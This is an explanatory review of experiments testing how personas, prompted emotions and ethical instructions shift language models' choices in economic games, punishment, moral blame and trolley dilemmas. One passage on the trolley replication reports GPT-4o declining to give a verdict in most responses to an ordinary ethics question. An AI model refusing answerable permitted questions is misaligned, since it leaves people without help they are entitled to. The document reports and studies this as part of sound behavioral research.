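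Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by a constant λ, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. The scaling shouldn't affect a player who cares only about the penalties. In a single round, choosing A instead of B reduces the player's penalty by 4λ if the other player chooses A and by 2λ if the other player chooses B, so A is better at every scale. Over ten rounds, every plan's expected total changes by the same factor, so the best plan stays the best.

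The prediction assumes that the player cares about nothing else and doesn't react to how the numbers look. Han and colleagues point out that the interrogation story and the persona might also affect a model's choices, and neither changes with λ.

The next table shows the persona effect, which is the cooperation rate under the "cooperative" persona minus the rate under the "selfish" persona, in percentage points. A positive number means the personas worked as intended.

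| Model | Two smallest scales (λ = 0.01 and 0.1) | Eight larger scales (λ = 0.25 to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. At the larger scales, the personas worked as intended for Claude and Gemini and had no clear effect on GPT. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more under "selfish" at every scale. Over the whole experiment, Qwen3 cooperated in 7% of decisions when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish.

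The reversals in Claude and Gemini were abrupt. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, the persona effect rose from −23 to +21 points for Claude and from −58 to +12 for Gemini. It then stayed positive for both models as λ increased another 4,000-fold, to 1,000. A more gradual change would be more likely if the models were responding to the size of the stakes. At λ = 0.25, though, some penalties exceed 1 for the first time.

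These results undermine any general claim that a selfish persona makes models selfish. Even the average effect depends on which models a study includes. Across the five models, the average effect at the larger scales is about −11 points, meaning more cooperation under the selfish persona, but only two of the five clearly behaved that way. Han and colleagues also tested a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but put its results in an appendix because Google had labeled it a preview. It followed the personas at every scale, with an effect of +68 points at the larger ones. Including it changes the average from −11 to about +2.

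### Why the personas might reverse

The study doesn't identify a cause. For Qwen3 and Grok, Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the interrogation story doesn't make clear whom a "cooperative" suspect cooperates with. A model could think it means cooperating with the police instead of the other suspect. The neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B" don't resolve this ambiguity.

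Mistaking the penalties for rewards would also reverse the personas' effects. Option B would seem to give a higher reward whatever the other player did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), while both players would seem better off if they both chose A. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options swapped. A model that made this mistake but followed its persona perfectly would choose B when selfish and A when cooperative, the reverse of what the researchers expected.

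The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake easy to make, because they called the numbers penalties but told players to maximize a reward. Comparing the persona effect across languages would therefore help test this explanation. The researchers checked that they had recorded the payoffs correctly, but they didn't test whether the models understood them.

Neither explanation shows why Claude and Gemini reversed the personas only at the smallest payoff scales. Han and colleagues suggest four reasons the scale might matter.

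The first possible explanation is that the story and persona matter more when the penalties are small. Suppose staying in character is worth *v* penalty points to a cooperative player. In a single round, it will choose B if *v* exceeds the extra penalty of 2λ or 4λ, so the persona should matter more as λ shrinks. This fits Qwen3, whose reversed effect was 57 points at the largest scale and 90 at the smallest. But it can't explain Claude and Gemini, because making the persona matter more should strengthen its effect without changing its direction.

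Models may also process numbers below 1 differently, since such payoffs are rare in text and models split them into different tokens. In a small test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, adding a decimal place changed cooperation by about 1 point, while raising λ from 0.1 to 1 in the same format changed it by about 10 points. So the extra zero isn't the cause, but other features of the numbers could be.

A third possibility is that developers train their models differently after the initial training on text. This could explain differences between companies, but the two Gemini models come from the same company and responded in opposite directions at the smallest scales.

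Finally, models may have learned from human writing that bigger numbers matter more. If so, they learned a distorted version of how people behave. Higher stakes usually have modest effects on people, but Grok's cooperation rate, averaged over both personas, rose from 27% at λ = 0.01 to 91% at λ = 2.

GPT-5.4 Nano's near-zero effect at the larger scales is also ambiguous. Suppose a persona can shift cooperation by *s* points, and the model links it to the intended option in a share *q* of games and to the opposite option in the rest. The measured effect is then

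*qs* − (1 − *q*)*s* = (2*q* − 1)*s*.

An average of zero can mean either that the model ignores the persona (*s* = 0) or that it follows the persona strongly but interprets the options each way half the time (*q* = 0.5).

### Roles against payoff tables

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether agents follow their assigned role or their payoffs when the two conflict. Agents playing an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen group each chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In 41 "green" scenarios, it was a Nash equilibrium for all four to choose the environmentally friendly action. In 12 "tragedy" scenarios, it was an equilibrium for all four to choose the other action. In one of these, a trade embargo had made clean production impossible.

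The researchers ran each scenario with and without role descriptions, and with and without a payoff table. They repeated every combination five times on four small open-weight models. The results table shows how often the four agents reached an equilibrium when they could see the payoffs.

| Model | Green, with roles | Green, without roles | Tragedy, with roles | Tragedy, without roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
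| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.6% | 16.6% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 52.7% | 0% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.2% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |

When the payoffs were hidden, every model reached the green equilibrium in at least 89% of runs, with or without roles, and none reached the tragedy equilibrium in more than 7%.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the roles overrode the incentives. The zeros in the tragedy scenarios are striking because the industrialist's description included a preference for profit. In one scenario, polluting gave the industrialist at least 9.5 points and clean production at most 3.

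But a group reaches the equilibrium only if all four agents choose the right action, so an activist who always campaigns would keep the score at zero even if the industrialist always pollutes. The roles also didn't completely override the incentives in the payoff table. In the tragedy scenarios with hidden payoffs, all four agents chose the environmentally friendly action in 45% of Llama's runs and 58% of Mistral's. With visible payoffs, at least one agent chose the other action in every run.

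Even the condition without roles used a prompt close to a rational-agent persona. It described the agent as "a player in a strategic game" and told it to choose a best response to the others' expected actions, with Nash equilibrium as the standard. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of persona rather than a persona with a neutral baseline.

The game-theoretic instruction didn't reliably improve the models' reasoning. In the green scenarios with visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 17% of runs with this instruction and 75% with the role descriptions. A model that favored the less environmentally friendly action regardless of the payoffs would do well in the tragedy scenarios and badly in the green ones. Qwen's 90% in the tragedy scenarios is therefore weak evidence that it used the payoffs to find the equilibrium.

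### A detached philosophy student

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* tested richer characters in a repeated game with conversation. Twenty personas, each with a name, an age and a short life story, played 15 rounds in Portuguese against a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini. After talking, each player chose "split" or "steal", with the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma described at the start. Each of four small open-weight models played every persona at two randomness settings, for 160 sessions.

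Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral, split in every round of most sessions, even though the prompt told them to decide "based on who you are, not what seems fair" and the personas included a profit-focused car salesman and an unemployed man in debt. The two Gemma models varied more.

One persona, Rita, is rational in the sense of being unemotional. She is a philosophy student who sees everything rationally, doesn't let emotions sway her decisions and analyzes before acting. The researchers put her in an "Analytical" group, which split least and exploited its partner most. But the only other member was André, an economics student who loves gambling. Each played just eight sessions, and the group's result could reflect his taste for gambling as much as her lack of emotion.

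The results are harder to interpret because the partner had no fixed strategy and could react to Ministral's decision, which Ministral often revealed at the end of its message. Splitting could also be self-interested, as in other repeated games. Because every agent had a persona, we can't tell from the study how much any persona changed the model's usual play.

### When the role wins

A role seems most likely to override incentives when it gives the agent a reason apart from the payoffs to choose a particular action, and the action's name makes the connection obvious. For example, a model playing an activist can match the role to an action called "campaign" without using the payoffs. But "selfish" has no obvious link to "Option A", so a model has to work out from the payoffs whether a selfish agent would choose it, and can get the answer backwards.

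Incentives seem more likely to determine a model's choice when the prompt makes the payoff the goal and the model can tell which option serves it. The one-sentence goals in the dictator games met both conditions. In the environmental game, the prompt without roles met the first condition, but only the two Qwen models ever reached the tragedy equilibrium.

Sometimes a persona barely changes a model's default behavior. Ministral and phi4 cooperated about as much under one persona as another. Similarly, the biographies in the Federal Reserve study had little effect on most models' offers.

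No experiment has varied all these factors together. Manoranjan and Gaikwad came closest by testing seven wordings of the roles, including one that kept the role but made maximizing the payoff the agent's "primary objective". Across the wordings, a scenario produced 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes on average, and at most five. This shows that wording matters, but not whether the "primary objective" wording restored payoff-maximizing play.

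### Checks for a persona experiment

A convincing test of whether a persona makes models more selfish needs several checks:

- **A neutral control.** Researchers should run the same prompt without the persona and without any replacement advice on how to play. Han and colleagues compared "cooperative" only with "selfish", so their persona effect doesn't reveal which word changed the model's choices.

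- **Paraphrases.** The persona should have a similar effect in several wordings, including a trait ("You are selfish") and a goal ("You only care about your own payoff"). Researchers should also change the names and order of the options. They should score choices separately from explanations, because *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that a model's rhetoric and its strategy can diverge when researchers steer its internal activity.

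- **A comprehension test.** Before playing, the model should say which option gives it the better payoff against each possible move, and which option a selfish player would choose. The second question would catch a reversed persona. Knowing the rules isn't enough, as Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, found with the board game Ludo. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat made illegal moves less than 1% of the time, but all six models tested agreed with a program that looked several moves ahead in only 40% to 46% of positions.

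- **Several payoff scales.** These should include numbers below 1, and the game should appear with rewards as well as penalties. Han and colleagues also propose a version without numbers that only ranks the outcomes from best to worst. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since their whole study, including failed runs, cost less than $160.

- **Several models, with separate results for each.** In the payoff-scaling study, adding one model was enough to change the sign of the average persona effect.

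## Emotion, punishment and blame

Some persona prompts tell a model to set emotion aside instead of telling it to be selfish. Removing all emotion could make a model either harsher or milder, because pity and guilt hold people back from treating others badly, while anger and indignation can make people harsher. The result also depends on what counts as harsh.

### Four measures of harshness

| Measure | The harsher choice | What a payoff maximizer does in a single round |
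|---|---|---|
| Offers | Giving the other player little | Gives nothing as dictator, and as little as the responder will accept in the ultimatum game |
| Rejection | Turning down an unfair split | Accepts any positive amount |
| Costly punishment | Paying to reduce someone else's payoff | Never pays |
| Blame | Judging someone severely | Could judge either way, since the judgment doesn't affect its payoff |

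A payoff maximizer gives little, but it is also unusually lenient, rarely rejecting offers or punishing others. If a persona makes a model give less but also reject and punish more, the model isn't moving toward *Homo economicus*. Willingness to sacrifice someone for a better total outcome is a separate matter, because it can come from concern for everyone.

### Angry players

*EAI*, a paper by Mozikov, Severin and colleagues from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes an early test of emotion in these games. The system prompt told the model that it was feeling anger, sadness, happiness, disgust or fear, and that this could affect its choices. Some prompts gave no reason for the emotion, some connected it to the other player, and some gave an outside cause.

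The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2. They played the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a coordination game, and answered questions about ethics and stereotypes. The table shows GPT-3.5's averages over five runs of the dictator and ultimatum games.

| Emotion in the prompt | Given as dictator | Offered as proposer | Splits accepted as responder |
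|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| Anger | 22% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Disgust | 27% | 28% | 5% |
| Fear | 32% | 37% | 24% |
| Sadness | 34% | 37% | 15% |
| Happiness | 40% | 37% | 62% |

Anger made GPT-3.5 harsher in all three roles. As responder, it rejected practically all of the researchers' six fixed splits, at least one of which gave it 80% or more of the money, so it was not only punishing unfairness. Yadav and colleagues note that people also often reject extremely generous offers, which can seem manipulative, but an acceptance rate near zero looks more like a caricature of anger. The neutral acceptance rate was 47% in the first run and 26% to 30% in the other four, but anger had a much larger effect than this variation.

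With English prompts, anger made all 11 models reject offers more often, and nine of them gave less in the dictator game. In the human experiments that Mozikov and colleagues used for comparison, angry people offered more. The models' behavior may therefore reflect a popular idea of how angry people act.

In the prisoner's dilemma, models defected more under anger and fear, particularly the larger ones, and cooperated more under happiness. Emotion also affected moral judgments, though GPT-4's changed least. Under negative emotions, two Llama 2 models tended to call any action wrong, so they recognized more wrong actions but also condemned more acceptable ones.

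### Reasoning about an emotion

Later work suggests why prompted emotions have such exaggerated effects. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave emotions to Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a control vector for it while the model ran.

When the prompt specified an emotion, the model's written reasoning was a calm account of what someone who felt that way should choose. Even mild fear made it refuse almost every gamble, however favorable. The control vector made the reasoning sound emotional. Its effects were smaller and less reliable, but the model's choices depended more on how good the gamble was than they did with a prompted emotion.

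Some emotions made Qwen3 harsher by one measure and more generous by another. Sadness made it reject more unfair offers as a responder but give more as a dictator, as it does in people. Disgust also increased rejections, and anger made it punish more severely in short legal cases. But the anger vector also made Qwen3 assign more welfare assistance, whereas angry people assign less than people in a neutral state.

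Tak and colleagues measured consistency separately, by testing whether the model's choices satisfied four standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. Both ways of adding emotion modestly lowered this model's consistency score, and stronger emotion lowered it more. The test doesn't show whether a more consistent model would be kinder or more selfish.

Results from other small models are mixed. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that steering several of them toward an emotion shifted their choices as responders in the ultimatum game in the direction seen in people. Gemma models also changed their decisions, but almost never consistently in the human direction. In a game about escalation, the match with people was weak or slightly negative for several models, though some negative scores were so near zero that they hardly count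 as reversals.

### Paying to punish a stranger

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of humans and models on punishment. In its game, one player divides 30 points with a second player, who has no say. The split is either equal or favors the first player, by as much as 20 to 10. An observer with 10 points can then give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. The second player's earnings don't change, and the observer meets a new pair in every round.

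Neither a payoff maximizer nor an agent that cares only about total points would pay to punish here, because punishment destroys points and compensates nobody. Yet the 1,017 participants often punished, and did so more when the split was more unequal and less when punishment cost more.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 to simulate each person. All four models punished more often than people did. Their punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. They generally gave less weight to the cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment was more expensive. Liu and colleagues had told the models that an equal split may be fair and that no other split was completely fair, which may have contributed to the jump.

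In this main experiment, players also rated how positive or negative they felt, and how strongly, after seeing each split and again after deciding. A second experiment removed these ratings for some rounds. Both people and models punished more when they had to report their emotions. The increase was about as large in o3-mini as in people and larger in the other three models.

Taking emotion out of the task made these models more lenient. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have emotion-like states that guide their decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a very negative number tends to make a choice that fits it. To check whether any extra task would have the same effect, the researchers had some participants solve a math problem instead, but they report this check only for people.

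They also estimated how well each factor predicted punishment. Emotional ratings were the strongest predictor for the two reasoning models, while fairness was the strongest for people, followed by cost. But the ratings depend on how unfair the split is, so this doesn't show that emotion caused the punishment. The reasoning models were also more sensitive to cost than the other two models. That fits Li and Shirado's earlier finding that o1 punished less often than GPT-4o, although DeepSeek-R1 punished more than V3 in the same experiment.

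### Blaming an emotional narrator

Judges lose no payoff by blaming someone, so blame can reveal harshness that a payoff would otherwise restrain. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had seven models rate how morally acceptable actions were, from 1 to 7. They presented each action in its original form, with a positive emotion, and with a negative emotion. For example, a narrator who buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter might be "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". The main test used 4,678 situations involving disputed norms, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

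A second test used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four. The claims in each group differed by only a few words, and two of them were unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because his brother has died. In a reversal, adding an emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher on average than the reasonable ones.

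| Model | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

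The first two columns of changes come from the main test. Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions raise acceptability, negative emotions lower it, and more capable models are less susceptible. In this test, positive emotions raised acceptability in six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered it in five. In the test of deservingness, negative emotions lowered the average rating in all seven. The most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, did change little, and emotion reversed the order of average ratings in no more than 4% of their groups. The paper highlights a figure of 20%, which comes from the smallest Llama model. It describes these as reversed binary judgments, but the models didn't give yes-or-no verdicts, and the figure refers to the order of average ratings.

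Some of these shifts may be sensible, because the narrator's emotion gives the model information about the person it is judging. Remorse raised acceptability even though it is a negative emotion, and relief lowered it. A narrator who feels remorse apparently recognizes that they did wrong, while relief can suggest that the narrator expected to get into trouble.

Four human raters judged 100 of the situations. Their average rating rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with a positive emotion and to 4.07 with a negative one. On average, then, they didn't penalize negative emotion as most of the models did. But one rater followed the models' pattern, and the effect of negative emotion ranged from −0.26 to +0.85 across raters. Four people are too few to establish how people in general respond.

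### Personas that blame more

A persona can also change whom a model blames. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 500 personas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Each persona combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The models read 131 everyday conflicts about relationships and rated who was more to blame, from 1 (strongly the narrator) to 5 (strongly the others). The researchers chose conflicts that divided people, with an average human score of 3.

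GPT-4o scored 2.86 without a persona, so it blamed narrators slightly more than people did. In every model except Qwen3, all persona groups averaged below 3. Politics and personality had the strongest effects. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most and libertarian-left personas least. Conscientious personas blamed the narrator more, while agreeable and open ones blamed the narrator less.

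This scale divides blame between the narrator and everyone else in the story, so a persona that blames the narrator more has to blame the others less. It can't measure whether a persona condemns people more severely overall. None of the personas described the model as rational or unemotional. Low agreeableness comes closest, since disagreeable people tend to be less warm, but they can also be hot-tempered.

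### Telling a model that it has no emotions

Adding an emotion to a prompt is a different test from telling a model that it has none. Suppose that anger-like tendencies add *a* to a model's harshness on some measure and sympathy-like tendencies subtract *c*. An angry persona increases *a*. An unemotional persona should set both to zero, changing the model's harshness by *c* − *a*. If sympathy mainly affects gifts and anger mainly affects punishment, the unemotional persona would make the model both give less and punish less. If neither tendency affects the model under a neutral prompt, the persona would change nothing. The patients with ventromedial brain damage can't test this prediction, because they weren't simply unemotional.

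None of these studies of punishment and blame told a model that it had no emotions or should decide by logic alone, and no direct test seems to have been published. Mozikov and colleagues call their neutral condition "no emotion", but this appears to mean only that the prompt didn't assign one. The punishment experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest, because removing the emotional ratings lowered punishment, but each simulated player's persona still included a score for emotional reactivity. The split-or-steal experiment did include an unemotional persona, the detached philosophy student, but that game didn't involve punishment.

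In a direct test, the prompt "You have no emotions" might affect a model partly by bringing up emotion, since asking models about their emotions was enough to raise punishment. Researchers could compare it with "Decide by logic alone", which doesn't mention emotion, and with a neutral prompt. None of the prompts should state a goal, because a model told to be unemotional and to maximize its payoff would have a reason to stop punishing whether or not emotion played a part.

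A model given such a prompt might also work out how an unemotional character ought to behave, as Qwen3 did with fear. It could then copy the cold logician of fiction, who keeps the money and accepts any offer. Reducing the emotional directions in the model's internal activity, without mentioning emotion in the prompt, would help separate this imitation from the effect of emotion itself.

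## Moral dilemmas and the willingness to sacrifice

A model told to be rational or unemotional might become more willing to sacrifice one person to save several if it took the instruction to mean that only consequences matter. No published experiment seems to have tested the instructions "rational", "logical" or "without emotion" on their own in such dilemmas. The closest evidence comes from studies of reasoning models, explicit ethical instructions and personas that partly resemble a rational agent.

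### The switch, the footbridge and the surgeon

In the switch case, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley is heading toward five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, which Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced in 1976, the only way to save the five is to shove a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both cases trade one life for five, but most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man.

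Psychologists have linked this difference to specific features of the stories. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used several of them to label moral dilemmas for language models. One feature is whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The man's body stops the trolley, so the plan needs him, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. Another is whether the decision-maker uses personal force. People's judgments also depend on whether the victim would have died anyway and whether the decision-maker benefits.

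In a third case, a surgeon has five patients who each need a different organ, and a healthy patient who has come in for routine tests is a match for all of them. The surgeon can save the five by killing her.

A strict utilitarian would pull the lever, push the man off the footbridge and, if there were no further consequences, take the organs. Approval of pulling the lever is weak evidence of utilitarianism because most people who aren't utilitarians also approve of it. Responses to the footbridge and surgeon cases are more informative.

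### What an extreme shift would look like

Suppose a model approves of killing *k* people to save *n* whenever *n* > *wk*, where *w* is the weight it puts on not killing. A strict utilitarian has a *w* of 1, and someone who would never kill has an infinite *w*. A model with a *w* of 4 approves of pushing one man to his death to save five, but a model with a *w* of 6 does not. A model with a *w* of 1.2 approves of killing four people to save five.

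A dilemma with five lives on one side and one on the other shows only whether *w* is above or below 5. If a persona changes a model's answer from no to yes, *w* may have dropped slightly or all the way to 1. To tell whether the shift is extreme, researchers have to vary the numbers and see whether the model accepts harm for small gains. They also have to vary consent and rights. If the model treats an unwilling victim like a volunteer, or the surgeon's patient like the person on the side track, it now considers only the total.

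*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did not use personas, but it varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemma was presented as text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio improved. Llama-3.2-90B acted about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. A strict utilitarian would switch from never acting to always acting once the ratio passed 1:1, so this model was far from strictly utilitarian. When the same dilemmas were presented as images, many of the models responded much less to the ratio.

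### Harming people and helping strangers

Utilitarianism requires both a willingness to sacrifice others and impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures the two separately. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four are about instrumental harm, such as the statement that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. Five are about impartial beneficence, such as the statement that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a great deal of good.

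In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) gave the scale to 15 models without personas. They used six versions of the instructions, some with the answer options reversed, and asked for each rating ten times per version. The table compares some of the results with those of 282 laypeople.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 3.65 | 3.31 |
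| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly reject instrumental harm and strongly endorse impartial beneficence. The data support the first claim well. Of the eleven models that answered the harm statements consistently enough to score, nine rejected harm significantly more than people did. Support for the second claim comes mostly from smaller models. GPT-4 matched people on impartial beneficence, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower than people did.

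All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact scores are out of date. But the pattern matters for personas because a low starting score for instrumental harm has a lot of room to rise. If a "rational" persona raised that score and left the score for impartial beneficence unchanged, the model's answers would be harsher without showing any more concern for everyone's welfare.

### Do reasoning models sacrifice more people?

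Joshua Greene's research on moral psychology suggests that people who deliberate make more utilitarian judgments. Jürgen Pfeffer, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl asked whether the same is true of language models in *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?* (2025). They found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o in both trolley cases, and took this as clear evidence that reasoning causes a "utilitarian turn".

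Their prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, then asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no along with the number of people who would die. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with four OpenAI models and then reworded the prompt. One version described the scenario in full. Another asked whether the act was "morally permissible" instead of whether the user should do it. The table shows how often each model said yes, out of 100 answers.

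| Model | Switch: original / described / "permissible" | Footbridge: original / described / "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% / 100% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% / 100% / 100% | 7% / 0% / 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% / 100% / 100% | 2% / 71% / 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% / 94% / 97% | 5% / 43% / 9% |

In the switch case, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models came mostly from the original wording. GPT-4o rarely said yes or no to that prompt, and in 69% of its responses it refused to answer or gave no clear verdict. With either rewording, it approved of pulling the lever almost every time.

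Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the "Should I" question, which makes the prompt a request for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version that described the problem changed only the opening of the prompt, and GPT-4o answered yes every time. The refusals may have been triggered by asking for advice about a problem that the prompt names but doesn't describe. The "permissible" version also isn't quite equivalent to the original, since someone can think an act is permissible without recommending it.

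The footbridge results support Pfeffer and colleagues better. GPT-4o never approved of pushing the man, while o3-mini approved in 71% of answers and o3 in 43% when the prompt described the scene. With the original prompt, the reasoning models usually refused to answer, which hid most of this difference. GPT-4o mini approved in 92% of answers, but this may partly reflect a bias toward the word "yes". In the switch case, it said "yes" even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

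Reasoning may therefore make a model more likely to approve of using someone as a means, but these models also differ in other ways. Even o3 approved of pushing in fewer than half of its answers under every wording, so its shift wasn't extreme.

In the replication, GPT-4o said yes to the original switch prompt 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14, although the model version and settings were the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other surrounding software. A researcher who ran the control one week and the persona the next could have mistaken that drop for an effect of the persona.

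### Telling a model which ethics to use

An explicit ethical instruction is a stronger intervention than the word "rational" because it specifies what should count. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas with four kinds of prompt and collected 65,575 decisions. The first kind gave no ethical guidance. The second was deontological, treating some acts as wrong however much good they do, and stated that human dignity is absolute and the number of lives saved is irrelevant. The third told the model to balance dignity against the lives saved, and the fourth told it to save as many lives as possible.

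| Instruction | GPT-4 chose to sacrifice | o3-mini chose to sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Dignity is absolute | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity and lives saved | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

People chose the sacrifice in 52% of cases on average, so both models were more utilitarian than people even without being instructed to be. GPT-4 remained so when told to decide on deontological grounds, while the reasoning model o3-mini followed the same instruction closely. The older GPT-3.5 declined to decide in 69% of cases under the dignity instruction and 80% under the balancing one.

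Engel and colleagues also conclude that o3-mini failed to balance dignity against saving more people. But they told the model that saving far more people should be relevant, so a model could weigh both principles and still usually choose to save the five. They didn't specify how much weight dignity should get, so it is hard to say how often a model should choose the five if it is following the instruction.

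The averages also hide large differences between cases. In the switch case, GPT-4 pulled the lever every time under all four instructions. In the footbridge case, it pushed the man about 6% of the time without guidance and 80% of the time when told to save as many lives as possible. It never pushed him when told that dignity is absolute, so in this case it did follow that instruction.

In the surgeon's case, GPT-4 chose to take the healthy patient's organs at least 99% of the time under every instruction. This result may reflect the wording of the question rather than extreme disregard for consent. Engel and colleagues adapted dilemmas that didn't involve a trolley by adding a sentence about a lever, such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." If the surgeon's case ended that way, GPT-4 may have responded to a familiar question about levers and to a sentence that mentions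 only the benefit.

The added sentence is less of a problem for o3-mini, because the comparison that matters is between instructions. Without guidance, o3-mini declined to take the organs 72% of the time, but when told to save as many lives as possible, it took them every time. This is the experiments' clearest sign that a short instruction can produce an extreme result, although this instruction stated the goal outright, while a prompt that says only "be rational" leaves the model to supply one.

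Dilemmas in which the decision-maker is the victim can show whether an instruction pushes a model toward utilitarianism or toward self-interest. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared ten prompts, including utilitarian, egoist, altruist and deontological ones, across 27 trolley scenarios. In a scenario about self-sacrifice, which 82% of the public favored, models answered yes every time only with the default and utilitarian prompts. They answered yes 69% of the time with the deontological prompt and 29% of the time with a prompt to follow the law.

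### Personas on trial

Early experiments with personas mostly tested whether they made a model's judgments more human. In 2023, Nie and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models 62 moral stories and compared its verdicts with the majority view of 25 people per story, with "no clear majority" as a possible result. Adding a persona didn't reliably bring the model closer to people's judgments. It matched them on 32% of stories without a persona and 29% on average with one, ranging from 19% to 37% depending on the persona.

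Later experiments used more capable models and recorded what the personas changed. In the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. Researchers have put similar questions to models fine-tuned to act as *Homo economicus*. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) instead used ordinary persona prompts. They gave 10,000 scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with 14 personas in opposing pairs such as old and young or religious and non-religious.

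They scored nine preferences, including sparing more people, sparing humans over pets and sparing people of higher status. Each score ran from −1 to 1. They then measured the distance between two opposing personas as

*d* = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + … + (*a*₉ − *b*₉)²],

where *a* and *b* are the two personas' scores. The largest distance for GPT-4o, 0.48, was between a conservative and a progressive. Conservative and progressive people gave much more similar answers. The progressive persona even reversed GPT-4o's usual preference for saving people of higher status, whereas no demographic group of humans reversed any of the nine preferences.

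The political personas seem to have produced caricatures, much as the angry personas did in the economic games. A large *d* can come entirely from a change in which people the model favors, so it doesn't show that a persona made the model more willing to sacrifice people for a better total outcome. Also, none of the 14 personas was rational or unemotional.

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) includes a persona that comes closer. Persona 86 is a "skeptical statistician" who worries about people misreading a technique for simplifying data. Fifteen models answered a 30-item questionnaire about five moral concerns as each of 100 personas, usually ten times per question. The table gives averages across models on a scale from 0 to 5.

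| Concern | No persona | Skeptical statistician |
|---|---|---|
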